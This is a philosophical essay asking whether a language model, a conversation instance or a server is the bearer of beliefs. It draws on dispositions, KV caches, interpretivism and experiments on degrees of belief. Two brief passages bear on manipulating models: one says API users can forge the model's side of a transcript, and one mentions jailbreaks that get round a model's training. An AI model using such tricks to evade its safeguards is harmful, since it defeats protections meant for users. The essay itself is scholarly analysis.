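Many dispositions seem to depend only on what a thing is like in itself. An exact duplicate of a fragile glass is also fragile, wherever it is. In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that other dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can have one while a perfect duplicate lacks it. One of her examples is a key with the power to open a certain door. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses that power, although the key itself hasn't changed. If the file's disposition is of this kind, its beliefs would depend on what equipment is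 around. One file could believe that Paris is the capital of France while an identical file, in a world without working computers, believed nothing. That's odd, because we don't usually think that a person loses a belief when something outside her breaks, or when a gag stops her from answering.

In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), Park disputes McKitrick's definition and all six of her examples, and counts Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. In defence of their view, we might say that the key still has the power to open doors with a lock of a certain shape, but the door is no longer one of them. In the same way, the file would still be disposed to produce "Paris" when run on a suitable computer, even if no such computers were left.

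That sounds better for the file, but it raises another difficulty. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) notes that dispositions can come in pairs, with two things each disposed to respond to the other's presence and give the response jointly. If the file is disposed to produce "Paris" with a computer, the computer is likewise disposed to produce "Paris" with the file. But it would be absurd to conclude that a blank computer believes that Paris is the capital of France. The same computer is also disposed to produce "Rome" with a different file. So having one half of a paired disposition can't be enough for a belief.

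The defender can point out that the file, unlike the computer, explains why the answer is "Paris" and not "Rome", since the same computer would run a file that gave either answer. This is a good reason to say that the file contains the vehicle of the belief, but not that the file is its bearer. An encyclopedia also explains why its reader says "Paris", though the encyclopedia has no beliefs.

A file of weights on a disk lacks the disposition to answer questions, even if a service loads it automatically when a question arrives. With such a service, if someone asked for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" would follow. But Lewis explains why such a conditional can be true of something that lacks the disposition. In a case he takes from C. B. Martin, a dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the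 wire, yet the wire isn't live beforehand. Likewise, the stored file becomes part of something that can answer only when the question arrives.

The weights on an idle server are a harder case. They are in memory, the software is running, and only the question is missing, so the server is much like a sleeping person. No conversation is under way, so there is no instance, and anyone who holds that only instances have beliefs has to say that the question creates a new believer. Someone who prefers the divided proposal can say that the server, with its weights, believed all along that Paris is the capital of France. Of the things called "models", a loaded copy is the strongest candidate for having standing beliefs of its own. But a popular model has many loaded copies at once, so there would be many believers rather than the single one that all the conversations were supposed to share.

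### A paused conversation

The user in A types that the meeting has moved to Thursday, gets a reply, and goes home. The next morning she comes back and asks what day the meeting is. The service may have kept the KV cache overnight, or it may have deleted the cache and now have to rebuild it from the transcript. She gets the same answer either way and cannot tell which happened. Did anything believe overnight that the meeting was on Thursday?

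On Birch's view, no belief carries over from one step of a conversation to the next, because only the transcript and the weights link the steps. Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor at every appointment. If each doctor leaves a full transcript for the next, the patient gets well-informed care but still doesn't have a single doctor. A new doctor who reads that the patient is allergic to penicillin forms her own belief about it rather than taking over her colleague's. Birch adds that the activations at one step leave much about those at the next undetermined, partly because the program picks tokens with some randomness. Each step could reconstruct plausible beliefs and desires, but Birch expects them to differ substantially from those of the step before.

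Beckmann and Butlin reply that this leaves out attention. The keys and values behind the 64,000 links in Llama 3 70B come to about 16 million numbers, or 33 megabytes at two bytes each, while the transcript of 100 tokens takes up a few hundred bytes. But the same weights can recompute all of this from the transcript, so Claude's rhyming couplet is better evidence. From the line break onwards, attention carried the representation of "rabbit" forward and pushed each choice of word towards that ending. It thus passed on a plan that wasn't yet in the text, which a doctor's notes cannot do. Beckmann and Butlin think that the representation plays the essential role of an intention, because it forms before the action, directs it and brings about the result that it represents.

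Suppose the pause comes in the middle of the couplet, after "His hunger". If the service keeps the cache, the stored vectors at the line break still carry "rabbit". If it deletes the cache and later rebuilds it with the same weights, the new vectors carry "rabbit" too, although the word is nowhere in the transcript. So the clinic comparison, in which a different doctor reads the notes, is misleading in one respect. Rebuilding the cache is more like having an exact copy of the first doctor's brain, as it was before the first appointment, go through every appointment again word for word and end up with the same thoughts. The randomness also matters less on this picture, because the transcript records which token the program picked each time.

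Birch is nevertheless right that when a service deletes the cache, only text passes to the next server, which already has the weights. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and offer two ways of describing it. Each server might have its own instance, which begins by reconstructing the history of the one before. Or there might be one instance throughout, whose states lapse and come back. They find the second plausible because the earlier states produced the transcript from which the later ones arise. They think the problem would disappear if the service moved the cache itself.

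Their appeal to history matters because a transcript can record a conversation that never happened. Batitskaia (2026), in *A model remembers nothing*, describes how anyone using a model through a programming interface can write the model's side of a conversation and submit it as if the exchange had taken place. The model then continues as though the words were its own, since it has nothing to check them against. If someone forged the transcript of A token for token, the resulting cache would match the one rebuilt from the real conversation. The new instance would be just as ready to answer "Thursday", but it wouldn't be continuing an earlier conversation. So two matching caches can support the same beliefs even though only one of them belongs to an instance that existed yesterday.

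Birch has since answered Beckmann and Butlin in *Digital minds and effort levels*, which raises a difficulty for cases where the rebuilt cache is not a close copy. Suppose the user changes how hard the model should think, and the service writes that setting into the text ahead of the conversation. Every later token then gets somewhat different keys and values. If that change ends the instance, Birch says, the instance is as fragile as a Ming vase, and people attached to a particular AI companion may come to fear any such adjustment. If it doesn't, only "the same conversation as the same character" seems to persist, which Birch regards as plainly insufficient for mental states to persist. Whit quotes Birch's paper in *The Formula* in order to attack it, and replies that users like her already exist and find their companions quite robust.

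The dilemma is milder for beliefs than for whole minds, because we can say that some states persist and others don't. The message about Thursday is in the transcript, so practically any rebuild with the same weights will make that information available, whatever the effort setting. The plan to end on "rabbit" is more fragile and might not survive a rebuild.

### What a saved cache holds

If the service keeps A's cache overnight, the cache holds no occurrent states, such as a judgment, even though the program computed it while the model was active. The argument from inactivity applies to it just as it does to the weight file, because nothing is running it. The same is true of much of the cache even during a conversation. As the engineering reference *KV cache* explains, the keys and values for earlier tokens don't change once the program has computed them. They sit unused until a later token's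 query matches them. Beckmann and Butlin avoid the term "KV streams" for a related reason, since it names what the program stores but leaves out the query that retrieves it. A saved cache preserves what the "rabbit" plan needs to steer the next word, but it has no query, so the plan isn't steering anything while the conversation is paused.

A cache needn't come from a conversation. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) proposes training a small cache in advance on a long text, such as a patient's full medical record, so that the model can later answer questions about it. This takes far more computation than reading the text into a cache. Such a cache is a product of training, much as weights are, and it would be strange to call it a frozen judgment, since the judgment was never made in a conversation.

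Conversations can also share a cache. Freeman (2026), in *On Ollama, a model's memory type and its runner decide how much*, tested fifteen models on one computer with a set of instructions about 3,755 tokens long. Eight of them stored a separate entry for each token. When a new conversation began with the same instructions, the program kept the entries up to the point where the text diverged, and these eight models reused the instructions' cache in 119 of 120 new conversations. For that stretch of text, two conversations can use the same stored vectors, just as they use the same weights. So the divided proposal can't assume that every set of activations belongs to only one conversation. The other seven models carried a running state that changes with each token and can't go back to an arbitrary earlier point, so it would have no separate entry for "Thursday".

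On its own, the saved cache is only a means to produce a standing belief. It is even less self-sufficient than a weight file, because the keys and values are useless without the weights that computed them. Together with those weights, on a server ready for the user's next message, it is part of a system that will answer "Thursday" as soon as she asks. That is as good a case of a standing belief as a sleeper's belief about Paris. The natural bearer of the belief is A's instance, since a loaded copy of the weights without this cache lacks the information about when the meeting is.

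The case for a belief is weaker once the service deletes the cache, because rereading the transcript looks less like retrieval by Audi's test. Overnight there would be only a disposition to believe. A belief could then lapse because of how a company manages its storage, without anyone in the conversation noticing. That may seem wrong, but people sometimes fail to notice a similar lapse when they write down a date, forget it and learn it again from the diary the next morning.

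## How interpretivism chooses between the model and the conversation

We can know how a model stores "Paris" and computes "Thursday" without knowing whether the model or the conversation has the beliefs. According to interpretivism (often called "interpretationism"), a system believes something if and only if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as showing that belief. An interpretivist can therefore hope to decide between the model and the conversation by asking which one's behaviour makes the most sense when we attribute beliefs to it.

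### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett on interpretation

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. She notices that one man says "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining. She can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining only if she assumes that he tends to be right about the weather. If he were always wrong, the same sentence could mean that it is dry. So she has to work out his beliefs and his meanings together, and Davidson thought she should prefer an interpretation on which he is mostly consistent and right. Davidson also claimed, in a passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn", which turns this method into a theory of belief.

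In a 1974 paper, David Lewis asked how we could get to know a man called Karl from only the physical facts about him. We would look for beliefs and desires that someone with Karl's experience could reasonably have and that would make sense of what he does. Lewis let the interpreter use facts about Karl's insides as well as his behaviour.

DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* quotes in full Daniel Dennett's instructions for applying the method. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

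The recipe works on conversation A. The user has written that the budget meeting has moved to Thursday, and the assistant is there to help her. So we predict it will answer "Thursday" when she asks for the day, suggest a hotel for Wednesday night, and point out the clash if she mentions a dentist's appointment on Thursday. Each prediction needs a desire as well as a belief, because an assistant that believed the meeting was on Thursday but wanted her to miss it might well say "Friday".

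Dennett later called beliefs "real patterns". Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid. The rules apply only to individual squares, but keeping track of the glider makes the grid quicker to predict. On this view, a belief is real if leaving it out makes our predictions much harder to make.

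### What quasi-belief leaves open

Many philosophers think that behaviour isn't enough for belief. A machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table could behave just like a believer, and most people would deny that it believed anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". In the passages Congdon quotes, Chalmers stresses that he defines "quasi-belief" exactly as interpretivists define "belief", but that only interpretivists offer the definition as a theory of belief. We can then explain the hotel suggestion in A by a quasi-belief about Thursday and a quasi-desire to help, without first settling whether these are a real belief and a real desire.

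The definition also doesn't specify what has the quasi-belief. It refers only to "a system", and the model, the instance in A and the server are all systems in some sense. In a passage that DeVita quotes, Chalmers adds that an interpretation is good roughly if it makes sense of the system's behaviour and helps to predict more of it in a wide range of cases. To choose between the candidates, we need to know how well an interpretation of each meets that standard, and whether meeting it well is enough.

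### Accuracy, power and tractability

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretivism to language models in a 2025 manuscript, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, a good interpretation is accurate (its predictions come true), powerful (it yields predictions about many kinds of situation) and tractable (people can work out those predictions without much trouble). Goldstein and Lederman also want each believer to have a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and the system to be divided no more finely than necessary.

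Suppose we say that the model believes the meeting is on Thursday. This predicts the right answer in A and the wrong one in B. In a third conversation, where a user is asking about soup and has never mentioned a meeting, it predicts "Thursday" when the assistant would say that it doesn't know. If we instead attribute the belief to the instance in A, we get A right and make no false predictions about the others. This attribution also has enough predictive power, since it covers the reminder, the hotel and the dentist.

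Attributing the belief about Paris to the model gives the right predictions in all three conversations. Attributing it to the instance in conversation A gives equally good predictions, but only about A. Both attributions are tractable. We could in principle calculate the same predictions from the model's 70 billion weights, but nobody could do the arithmetic by hand.

We also make more accurate predictions if we treat A and the soup conversation as separate believers. Coherence doesn't require this, because the two don't contradict each other. But if we combined them into one believer with views about meetings and soup, we would expect it to mention the meeting when the user discussing soup said that she was free all day on Thursday, and it never would. Splitting A in two at the twentieth message, however, would mean writing "the meeting is on Thursday" on both lists without improving accuracy.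 The instance therefore seems to be about the right size for beliefs that come from the context.

These tests give a less clear answer for beliefs that come from training. What A says about Paris is a good guide to what B will say, as it would be if one thing had the belief. But seeing one thermostat switch on at 18 degrees also lets us predict what others of the same make will do, even though they are separate thermostats.

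### Chalmers's criteria

Chalmers uses five criteria to identify what users talk to. Beckmann and Butlin list them as interactivity, persistence, coherence, faithfulness and unity. A candidate is interactive if it processes the user's messages and produces the replies, persistent if it lasts through the conversation, and coherent if its apparent beliefs and desires fit together. It is faithful if the quasi-beliefs we attribute to it in our theory are those it appears to have, and unified if it is a single system.

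| | The model | The instance in A |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Absent if "the model" means a function, because computers do the processing | Present: it processes the message about Thursday and produces the answer |
| Persistence | Lasts longer than either conversation | Lasts through A unless the service switches to another model |
| Coherence | Agrees with itself about Paris but gives two days for the meeting | Agrees with itself about both |
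| Faithfulness | Poor if we say it has no view about the meeting, because in A it appears to have one | Good: it appears to believe both things and we say that it does |
| Unity | Doubtful, because nothing typed in A reaches B | Better, because attention links each part of A to the earlier parts |

An instance may not seem to be a single thing when several machines share the work of running it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats an answer from Chalmers, who compares the model's side of a conversation to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world may implement the cart, but the customer still has one cart, and it still holds what she put in it yesterday. A and B are separate in the way that two customers' carts are, since items put in one cart don't appear in the other.

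These are criteria for a conversational partner, and we shouldn't assume that everything that has beliefs must meet them. Standing beliefs can be brief, so requiring persistence through a whole conversation seems too strict. A sleeping person also has standing beliefs without interacting with anyone. Coherence and faithfulness matter more, because both concern which beliefs we should attribute.

The divided proposal has trouble with faithfulness. When the user in A asks for help with her trip, she appears to be dealing with one thing that knows both what the capital is and when the meeting is. On the divided proposal, her partner lacks a standing belief about Paris that it appears to have. A defender could say that this appearance is misleading, as it is when a salesman reads the answers off a screen. But the salesman's customer can discover this by asking him a question when the screen is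 off, and the user in A has no similar way to separate her partner from its general knowledge.

### Too much variation for one set of beliefs

Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman all reject the model as a bearer of beliefs and desires because its behaviour varies too much. The same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. A single list of beliefs and desires for the model would have to include both sides of many disputes, and a list that includes both "Thursday" and "Tuesday" doesn't help us predict either answer.

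This is a strong objection to attributing all the beliefs to the model. One response is to label each belief by conversation and say that in A the model believes the meeting is on Thursday, and in B it believes the meeting is on Tuesday. Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar response for a bearer that is present in many conversations at once. They compare it to a tree with many branches, and point out that a person can also believe different things at different times because of different experiences. The labels make the predictions accurate again, but labelling a belief by conversation serves the same purpose as attributing it to that conversation's instance. The comparison with a person is also imperfect, because someone who changes her mind can usually remember what she used to think, whereas nothing in B can recall A.

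The divided proposal can avoid the objection more easily by attributing to the model only the beliefs that survive most changes of context. The conspiracy theorist presumably still thinks Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can measure how many other beliefs survive.

Even so, the proposal has trouble with desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says that interpretivists must attribute belief and desire together, because we need both to explain an action. The assistant in A suggests a hotel in Paris because it believes that the meeting is in the French capital, believes that the capital is Paris, and wants to help this user. If the model has the belief about Paris and the instance has the desire to help her, no single agent has all of these states, and the usual kind of explanation fails. Similarly, if my neighbour believes there is beer in the fridge and I am thirsty, his belief and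 my thirst don't together explain why either of us would go to the fridge.

A defender might reply that the model has desires too. Goldstein and Lederman suggest that instances tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that the prompt adds further goals. Training produces the general tendencies, so we could attribute those to the model and the prompt's goals to the conversation. But helping this user with this trip depends on both sets of desires, so we would still need an agent that acts on the model's desires as well as its own. The simplest solution is to say that the instance wants to be helpful and believes that Paris is the capital. For an interpretivist, I think this is the best argument that the instance has both kinds of belief.

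### A count of beliefs

There is also an argument for the model, based on how much we have to write down. Suppose a model is taking part in 1,000 conversations. In all of them it behaves as if it had the same 500 general beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In each conversation it also has 5 local beliefs from the context, such as that the meeting is on Thursday. If we write a separate list for every conversation, we need:

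1,000 × (500 + 5) = 505,000 entries

If we write the 500 general beliefs once and then add the local ones, we need:

500 + (1,000 × 5) = 5,500 entries

The separate lists are about 92 times as long as the short version and don't help predict anything more, so an interpretivist who values tractability should use the short one. Like the divided proposal, it has one list for the model and a small one for each conversation.

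We could still head the shared list with either "The model believes these 500 things" or "Every instance believes these 500 things". The same 500 entries follow either heading, so the two lists are equally short and give the same predictions about every conversation. Similarly, "Every adult in France believes that Paris is the capital" replaces tens of millions of entries with one sentence, but nobody concludes from it that there is a believer besides the adults.

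Attributing a belief to every instance doesn't explain why the instances agree, but we can explain that by adding that they use the same weights. We also have to add something if we attribute the belief to the model, because we can't predict what instance A will say without assuming that each instance acts on what the model believes. So neither attribution clearly explains more than the other.

Goldstein and Lederman's warning against slicing too finely doesn't favour the model, even though one believer is fewer than a thousand. We need the thousand instances anyway to account for the local beliefs, so adding the model gives us 1,001 believers, compared with 1,000 if we attribute everything to the instances.

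A short list isn't even good evidence that the beliefs on it are widely shared. Suppose each conversation reverses 400 of the 500 general beliefs, though not always the same 400, and we record each reversal as an exception. The shared list with its exceptions now needs:

500 + 1,000 × (5 + 400) = 405,500 entries

That is still 99,500 fewer than in the separate lists, but it would be absurd to say the model believes 500 things when every conversation rejects four-fifths of them. The original example is persuasive because nearly all the conversations agree, and that agreement is compatible with either heading.

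### Robot vacuum cleaners

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", in that even simple systems can have them. In the passage Congdon quotes, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat occupies a certain space and wanting to cover it. Congdon thinks a notion this broad misses what is interesting about language models. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet talking to it is nothing like talking to a current model.

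DeVita adds that explanations in terms of quasi-attitudes are hollow, because they borrow the vocabulary of psychology without the mental states. They may also miss states that an AI system has but human psychology doesn't describe. DeVita prefers to describe how an AI system gets from a query to an output using an "information base" derived from its training data. This avoids the word "belief", but it doesn't settle whether the model or the conversation is in the resulting state. In conversation A, the query and the output are local to A, while the information about Paris comes from training that every conversation shares.

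An interpretivist can set a stricter test for having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from a supplemented version that adds further conditions. Dennett requires that attributing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test because we can predict its readings well from how mercury expands. The vacuum cleaner may fail too, if we can predict its behaviour well enough from its manual. The assistant in A does much better, because attributing beliefs to it is our only practical way to predict that it will suggest a hotel for Wednesday night.

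Because even simple machines can have quasi-beliefs, we can consider what bears them using robot vacuum cleaners, whose inner lives few of us have strong feelings about. Suppose two vacuum cleaners of the same make run the same software in different flats. Each has mapped its own flat, and both back away from stairs. We would naturally say that each machine quasi-believes both that its flat has a certain shape and that stairs are dangerous. It would be odd to attribute the map to the machine but the caution about stairs to the software.

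Each of these vacuum cleaners has its own copy of the software, while many instances of a language model may share one copy of the weights. Suppose the manufacturer moves the software to a central server that controls all the machines by radio but keeps their maps separate. The machine in the hall still stops at the top of the stairs, so an observer would have no new reason to say that it has lost its quasi-belief about the stairs. The observer might also attribute this quasi-belief to the server, but we don't need that claim to predict what the machine will do.

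### Deciding what the behaviour belongs to

To apply interpretivism, we interpret a thing's behaviour, which seems to require that we already know what the thing is. Lewis's example was a person, Karl, and a person's body usually settles which behaviour is theirs. With a language model, if we count the replies in A and B as the behaviour of one thing, it comes out inconsistent about the meeting, but if we count them as the behaviour of two things, each comes out consistent. So we may have chosen the bearer before we start interpreting.

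An interpretivist can answer that we should try different groupings and keep the one that gives the best interpretation. Beckmann and Butlin report Derek Shiller's distinction between starting from a physical system and starting from a functional pattern, which may be spread over many machines. Starting from patterns rules out some groupings. If we treated every second word of A as the behaviour of one thing, we would get nonsense. If we combined the first half of A with the second half of B, we would get a believer that forgets about Thursday for no reason.

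This answer narrows the choice but still leaves two interpretations that predict the same text. We can group all the replies under the model and label its beliefs by conversation, or group them under the instances and say that all the instances share certain beliefs.

A good interpretation can also treat the output of separate models as the work of one believer. Congdon suggests swapping models at every token, so that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take turns within a sentence, and expects the result to stay coherent. If it did, a reader would attribute one set of beliefs to one author, even though neither model's tokens would make sense alone and each model would use its own weights and cache. Someone who judges only by the text should count one believer, while someone who thinks a believer must be one connected system may count two, or none. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist at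 all, exist only at the level of single tokens, which would give each thread very little time to hold a belief.

Keeling and Street apply the same standard of efficient prediction but attribute beliefs to a different bearer, a character that the user and the model jointly sustain. They hold that the user's brain realises part of this character's mind. Behaviour alone seems unable to refute this view, since the user does help to determine what happens next. To exclude the user's brain, we would need to add that a believer's behaviour belongs to whatever system takes in the input and produces the output. This condition is reasonable and very close to Chalmers's criteria of interactivity and unity, but it concerns causes, and we don't get it from interpretation.

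### Prompts that reverse apparent beliefs

It may seem pointless to attribute beliefs to a language model if a single instruction can turn a helpful assistant into a villain. Congdon thinks that a quasi-belief that one prompt can invert is a "hyper-contextual prediction" about what text should come next. A user can also tell the assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, and the conversational partner more or less disappears. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

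We should expect some of these changes from a believer. If the user in A writes that the meeting has moved again, to Friday, an assistant that kept saying "Thursday" would be harder to interpret. Other prompts may change the apparent desires but not the beliefs. If a prompt casts the assistant as a villain who plans to rob the Louvre, the villain still needs to know that it is in Paris.

We can test harder cases by asking indirect questions. Suppose the user writes, "From now on, say that the capital of France is Lyon." The assistant will probably do so. If she then asks where to catch a train to the French parliament and it still directs her to Paris, the best interpretation is that it was playing along. If its answers about trains, hotels and ministries all change to match, an interpretivist should accept that it now believes the capital is Lyon, even though the instruction was a poor reason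 to believe it. Chalmers holds that a core of consistency is enough to begin interpreting a system, and that a system can have quasi-beliefs on some subjects but lack them on others where its answers are too erratic.

This protects the idea that something has beliefs, but it doesn't favor either the model or the instance. Prompts can change what a model appears to believe within a conversation as well as between conversations. As Beckmann and Butlin point out, a user can "jailbreak" an instance, getting round its training so that it suddenly behaves as if it had a new character. Anyone who rejects the model because it is inconsistent has to explain why an inconsistent instance is acceptable. The best explanation is probably that the later part of a conversation can still draw on the earlier part. After the change of character, the assistant in A can still tell the user that the meeting is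 on Thursday, but no instruction typed in B will make that information available there. People who want more consistency may prefer to attribute the beliefs to the role the model is playing.

### Several bearers at once

Interpretivism allows both the model and the instance to have beliefs. If a system is a believer whenever attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough, both may believe that Paris is the capital of France. We already talk this way about organisations. We might say that a bank and its economists both expect interest rates to fall, and we don't usually ask which of them really expects it.

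Beckmann and Butlin are open to the idea that language models may host more than one kind of mind. They mention Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, who think we can count language models at different levels for different purposes. An engineer about to edit the weights would reasonably ask what the model believes, because the edit will affect every conversation. A user who wants to know whether her assistant has understood the new date should ask what the instance believes.

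If both the model and each of its conversations can hold beliefs, then 1,000 open conversations would give us 1,001 believers that Paris is the capital of France. Their agreement wouldn't be 1,001 independent pieces of evidence, because they all rely on the same training.

Allowing several bearers also means giving up part of the divided proposal. If both the model and the conversation can have the standing belief about Paris, the proposal may still be right about the model, but the conversation is no longer limited to occurrent beliefs. The proposal is then only a claim about which beliefs all the conversations share, and someone who attributes every belief to instances can accept that too.

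### What representationalism would add

A representationalist wants our predictions to succeed but also requires an internal representation. If a user mentions a personal detail and the assistant later uses it, Beckmann and Butlin say that an interpretivist may attribute a belief on that basis, while a representationalist would also look for a representation with that content in the processing. In A, the representationalist would look at the keys and values that the model computed from the message about Thursday. If changing them to match "Friday" also changed the reminder and the night of the hotel, we would have good evidence that they guide what the assistant does.

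This requirement can exclude some things that behave like believers, such as the machine with the enormous table of replies, but it is less helpful for choosing between the model and the instance. Two companies might offer the same model, one running all its conversations from a single copy of the weights and the other giving each conversation its own copy. Users get the same answers from both, so an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour must say the same about the bearers in both cases. A representationalist can point out that the first company has one vehicle for the belief about Paris and the second has many. But one vehicle can serve several believers, as with the twins who share brain tissue, so we can't infer the number of bearers from the number of vehicles.

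A representation's role is a better guide. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that even on representationalist views, beliefs generally can't be separated from desires and must help to produce behaviour. The stored link between France and Paris helps to produce behaviour only when an instance uses it together with information about what the user wants. That gives a representationalist some reason to treat the instance as the believer, although someone could reply that the model plays the role through its instances.

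*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is optimistic about settling such matters, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model, which they can't do with a person. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one method, in which researchers check whether an internal state does what a belief, a desire or an intention characteristically does. If the state fits exactly one of these descriptions, they classify it accordingly. The paper calls this method powerful but holds that interpretability needs behaviour as well. If so, representationalists can't entirely avoid the difficulty about assigning behaviour. To find out whether a representation of "Thursday" works as a belief, they have to see what it leads some system to do, and decide whether that system is the instance in A or the model.

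## Experiments that compare beliefs across models and instances

Experiments can help an interpretivist decide whether to attribute beliefs to the model or to the instance. If a model gives similar answers in many separate conversations, one list of beliefs for all of them will predict those answers well. If answers that share a conversation's history are more alike than answers from separate conversations, a separate list for each conversation will predict them better. Smolin and Wilder measured how similar answers were both across separate conversations and within a shared history.

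### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Nine models answered yes-or-no questions based on incomplete information. The questions covered three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model read a short profile of a patient from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether one condition would have a higher average result than the other.

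For each case, they collected one response to each of 16 prompts. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, for instance as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Many of these decisions were equivalent. One prompt told the model to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of having the disease. Another told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the chance of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 20%. So someone with a definite degree of belief, who cares only about the stated stakes, should answer all three the same way.

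Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. For each decision j, they used the formula:

log odds of deciding "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log odds of z)

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). αⱼ reflects how readily the model answers "yes" to that prompt, and βⱼ must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Both are the same for all patients, and only z varies. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated z from the three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions and predicting the reports.

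For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning that they correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in which the model responded differently, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which were often more reluctant to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as an estimate of z from all the other responses.

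Each of the 16 prompts contained the whole case and started a new conversation. So z isn't the degree of belief of any one instance, because it predicts what one conversation will contain from what happened in others. Its predictive success isn't good evidence that the model is the believer either, because all 16 conversations contained the same patient profile. If 16 doctors from one medical school read the same file, a single number might predict their decisions well too, and we wouldn't conclude that the school had an opinion about the patient.

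### Five openings for each case

To look for differences between instances, Smolin and Wilder tested two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. They asked each model to reason about how likely the answer was, without asking for a number. They repeated this request five times per case, which produced five different openings because a model picks its words partly at random. They then continued each opening five separate times with a request for a probability, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 reports for each model in each domain.

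They summarised the results with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the reports on one case that is associated with the opening. Suppose a model reports probabilities of 55%, 65% and 75% after one opening, and 35%, 45% and 55% after another. The averages are 65% and 45%, and the overall average is 55%. We can calculate the correlation in three steps.

- Within each opening, the reports differ from their average by −10, 0 and 10. The squares of these differences add up to 400 over both openings. Dividing by 4 (six reports minus two averages) gives 100.
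- The two averages each differ from 55 by 10, so the squares add up to 200. Multiplying by the three reports per opening gives 600, and dividing by 1 (two openings minus one) leaves it at 600.
- The intraclass correlation is then (600 − 100) / (600 + 2 × 100) = 0.625, where the 2 is the number of reports per opening minus one.

We subtract 100 from 600 because random scatter would make the two averages differ somewhat even if the openings had no effect. A result of 1 would mean that all reports after the same opening were identical, and a result near 0 would mean that the opening made no difference. Smolin and Wilder typically found values around 0.5, so about half the variation in the reports on a case was associated with the opening.

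The figure only divides up the variation within a case, however small that variation is, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's beliefs belong to its instances. If the reports had been 55, 56 and 57 after one opening and 53, 54 and 55 after the other, the intraclass correlation would again be 0.625, though all six conversations would practically agree. If the average report also varied widely between patients, with a variance of 400, the openings would account for only about 0.4% of the variation across all the reports. If every conversation gives "Paris" as the capital of France, there is no variation to divide.

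Smolin and Wilder ran a further test that is more useful for choosing a bearer. They sampled 20 openings for each case and collected all 16 responses after each one. They then predicted some of the responses after one opening from either the other responses after that opening or responses after a different opening to the same case. Responses after a different opening usually predicted better than chance, but responses after the same opening generally did better, sometimes by a lot. Asking the assistant in another conversation therefore helps predict what it will decide about a patient in this one, but asking it in a continuation of the same conversation usually helps more. On questions like these, an interpretivist gains accuracy by attributing degrees of belief to instances.

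### Whether shared text explains the clustering

The five reports after one opening came from separate continuations, and none could draw on the others. Beyond the weights and the case, they shared only the text of the opening. In one sense, that text must explain why the reports clustered, since the text and the weights together determine practically everything the model computes. It remains unclear whether the opening expresses a view the instance has or is just an argument that would sway any reader. For example, an opening that dwells on a patient's age might raise a human reader's estimate too.

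An experiment could test this by giving Gemma an opening that DeepSeek wrote, or by presenting Gemma's own opening as a colleague's notes. If the reports clustered just as tightly, the clustering wouldn't depend on whose reasoning it was.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it change its answer, often after advice from a fictitious second model. In some conditions the transcript contained Gemma's first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one, but only 13.1% when it could. The conditions differed only in a single letter of the transcript and the words that referred to it.

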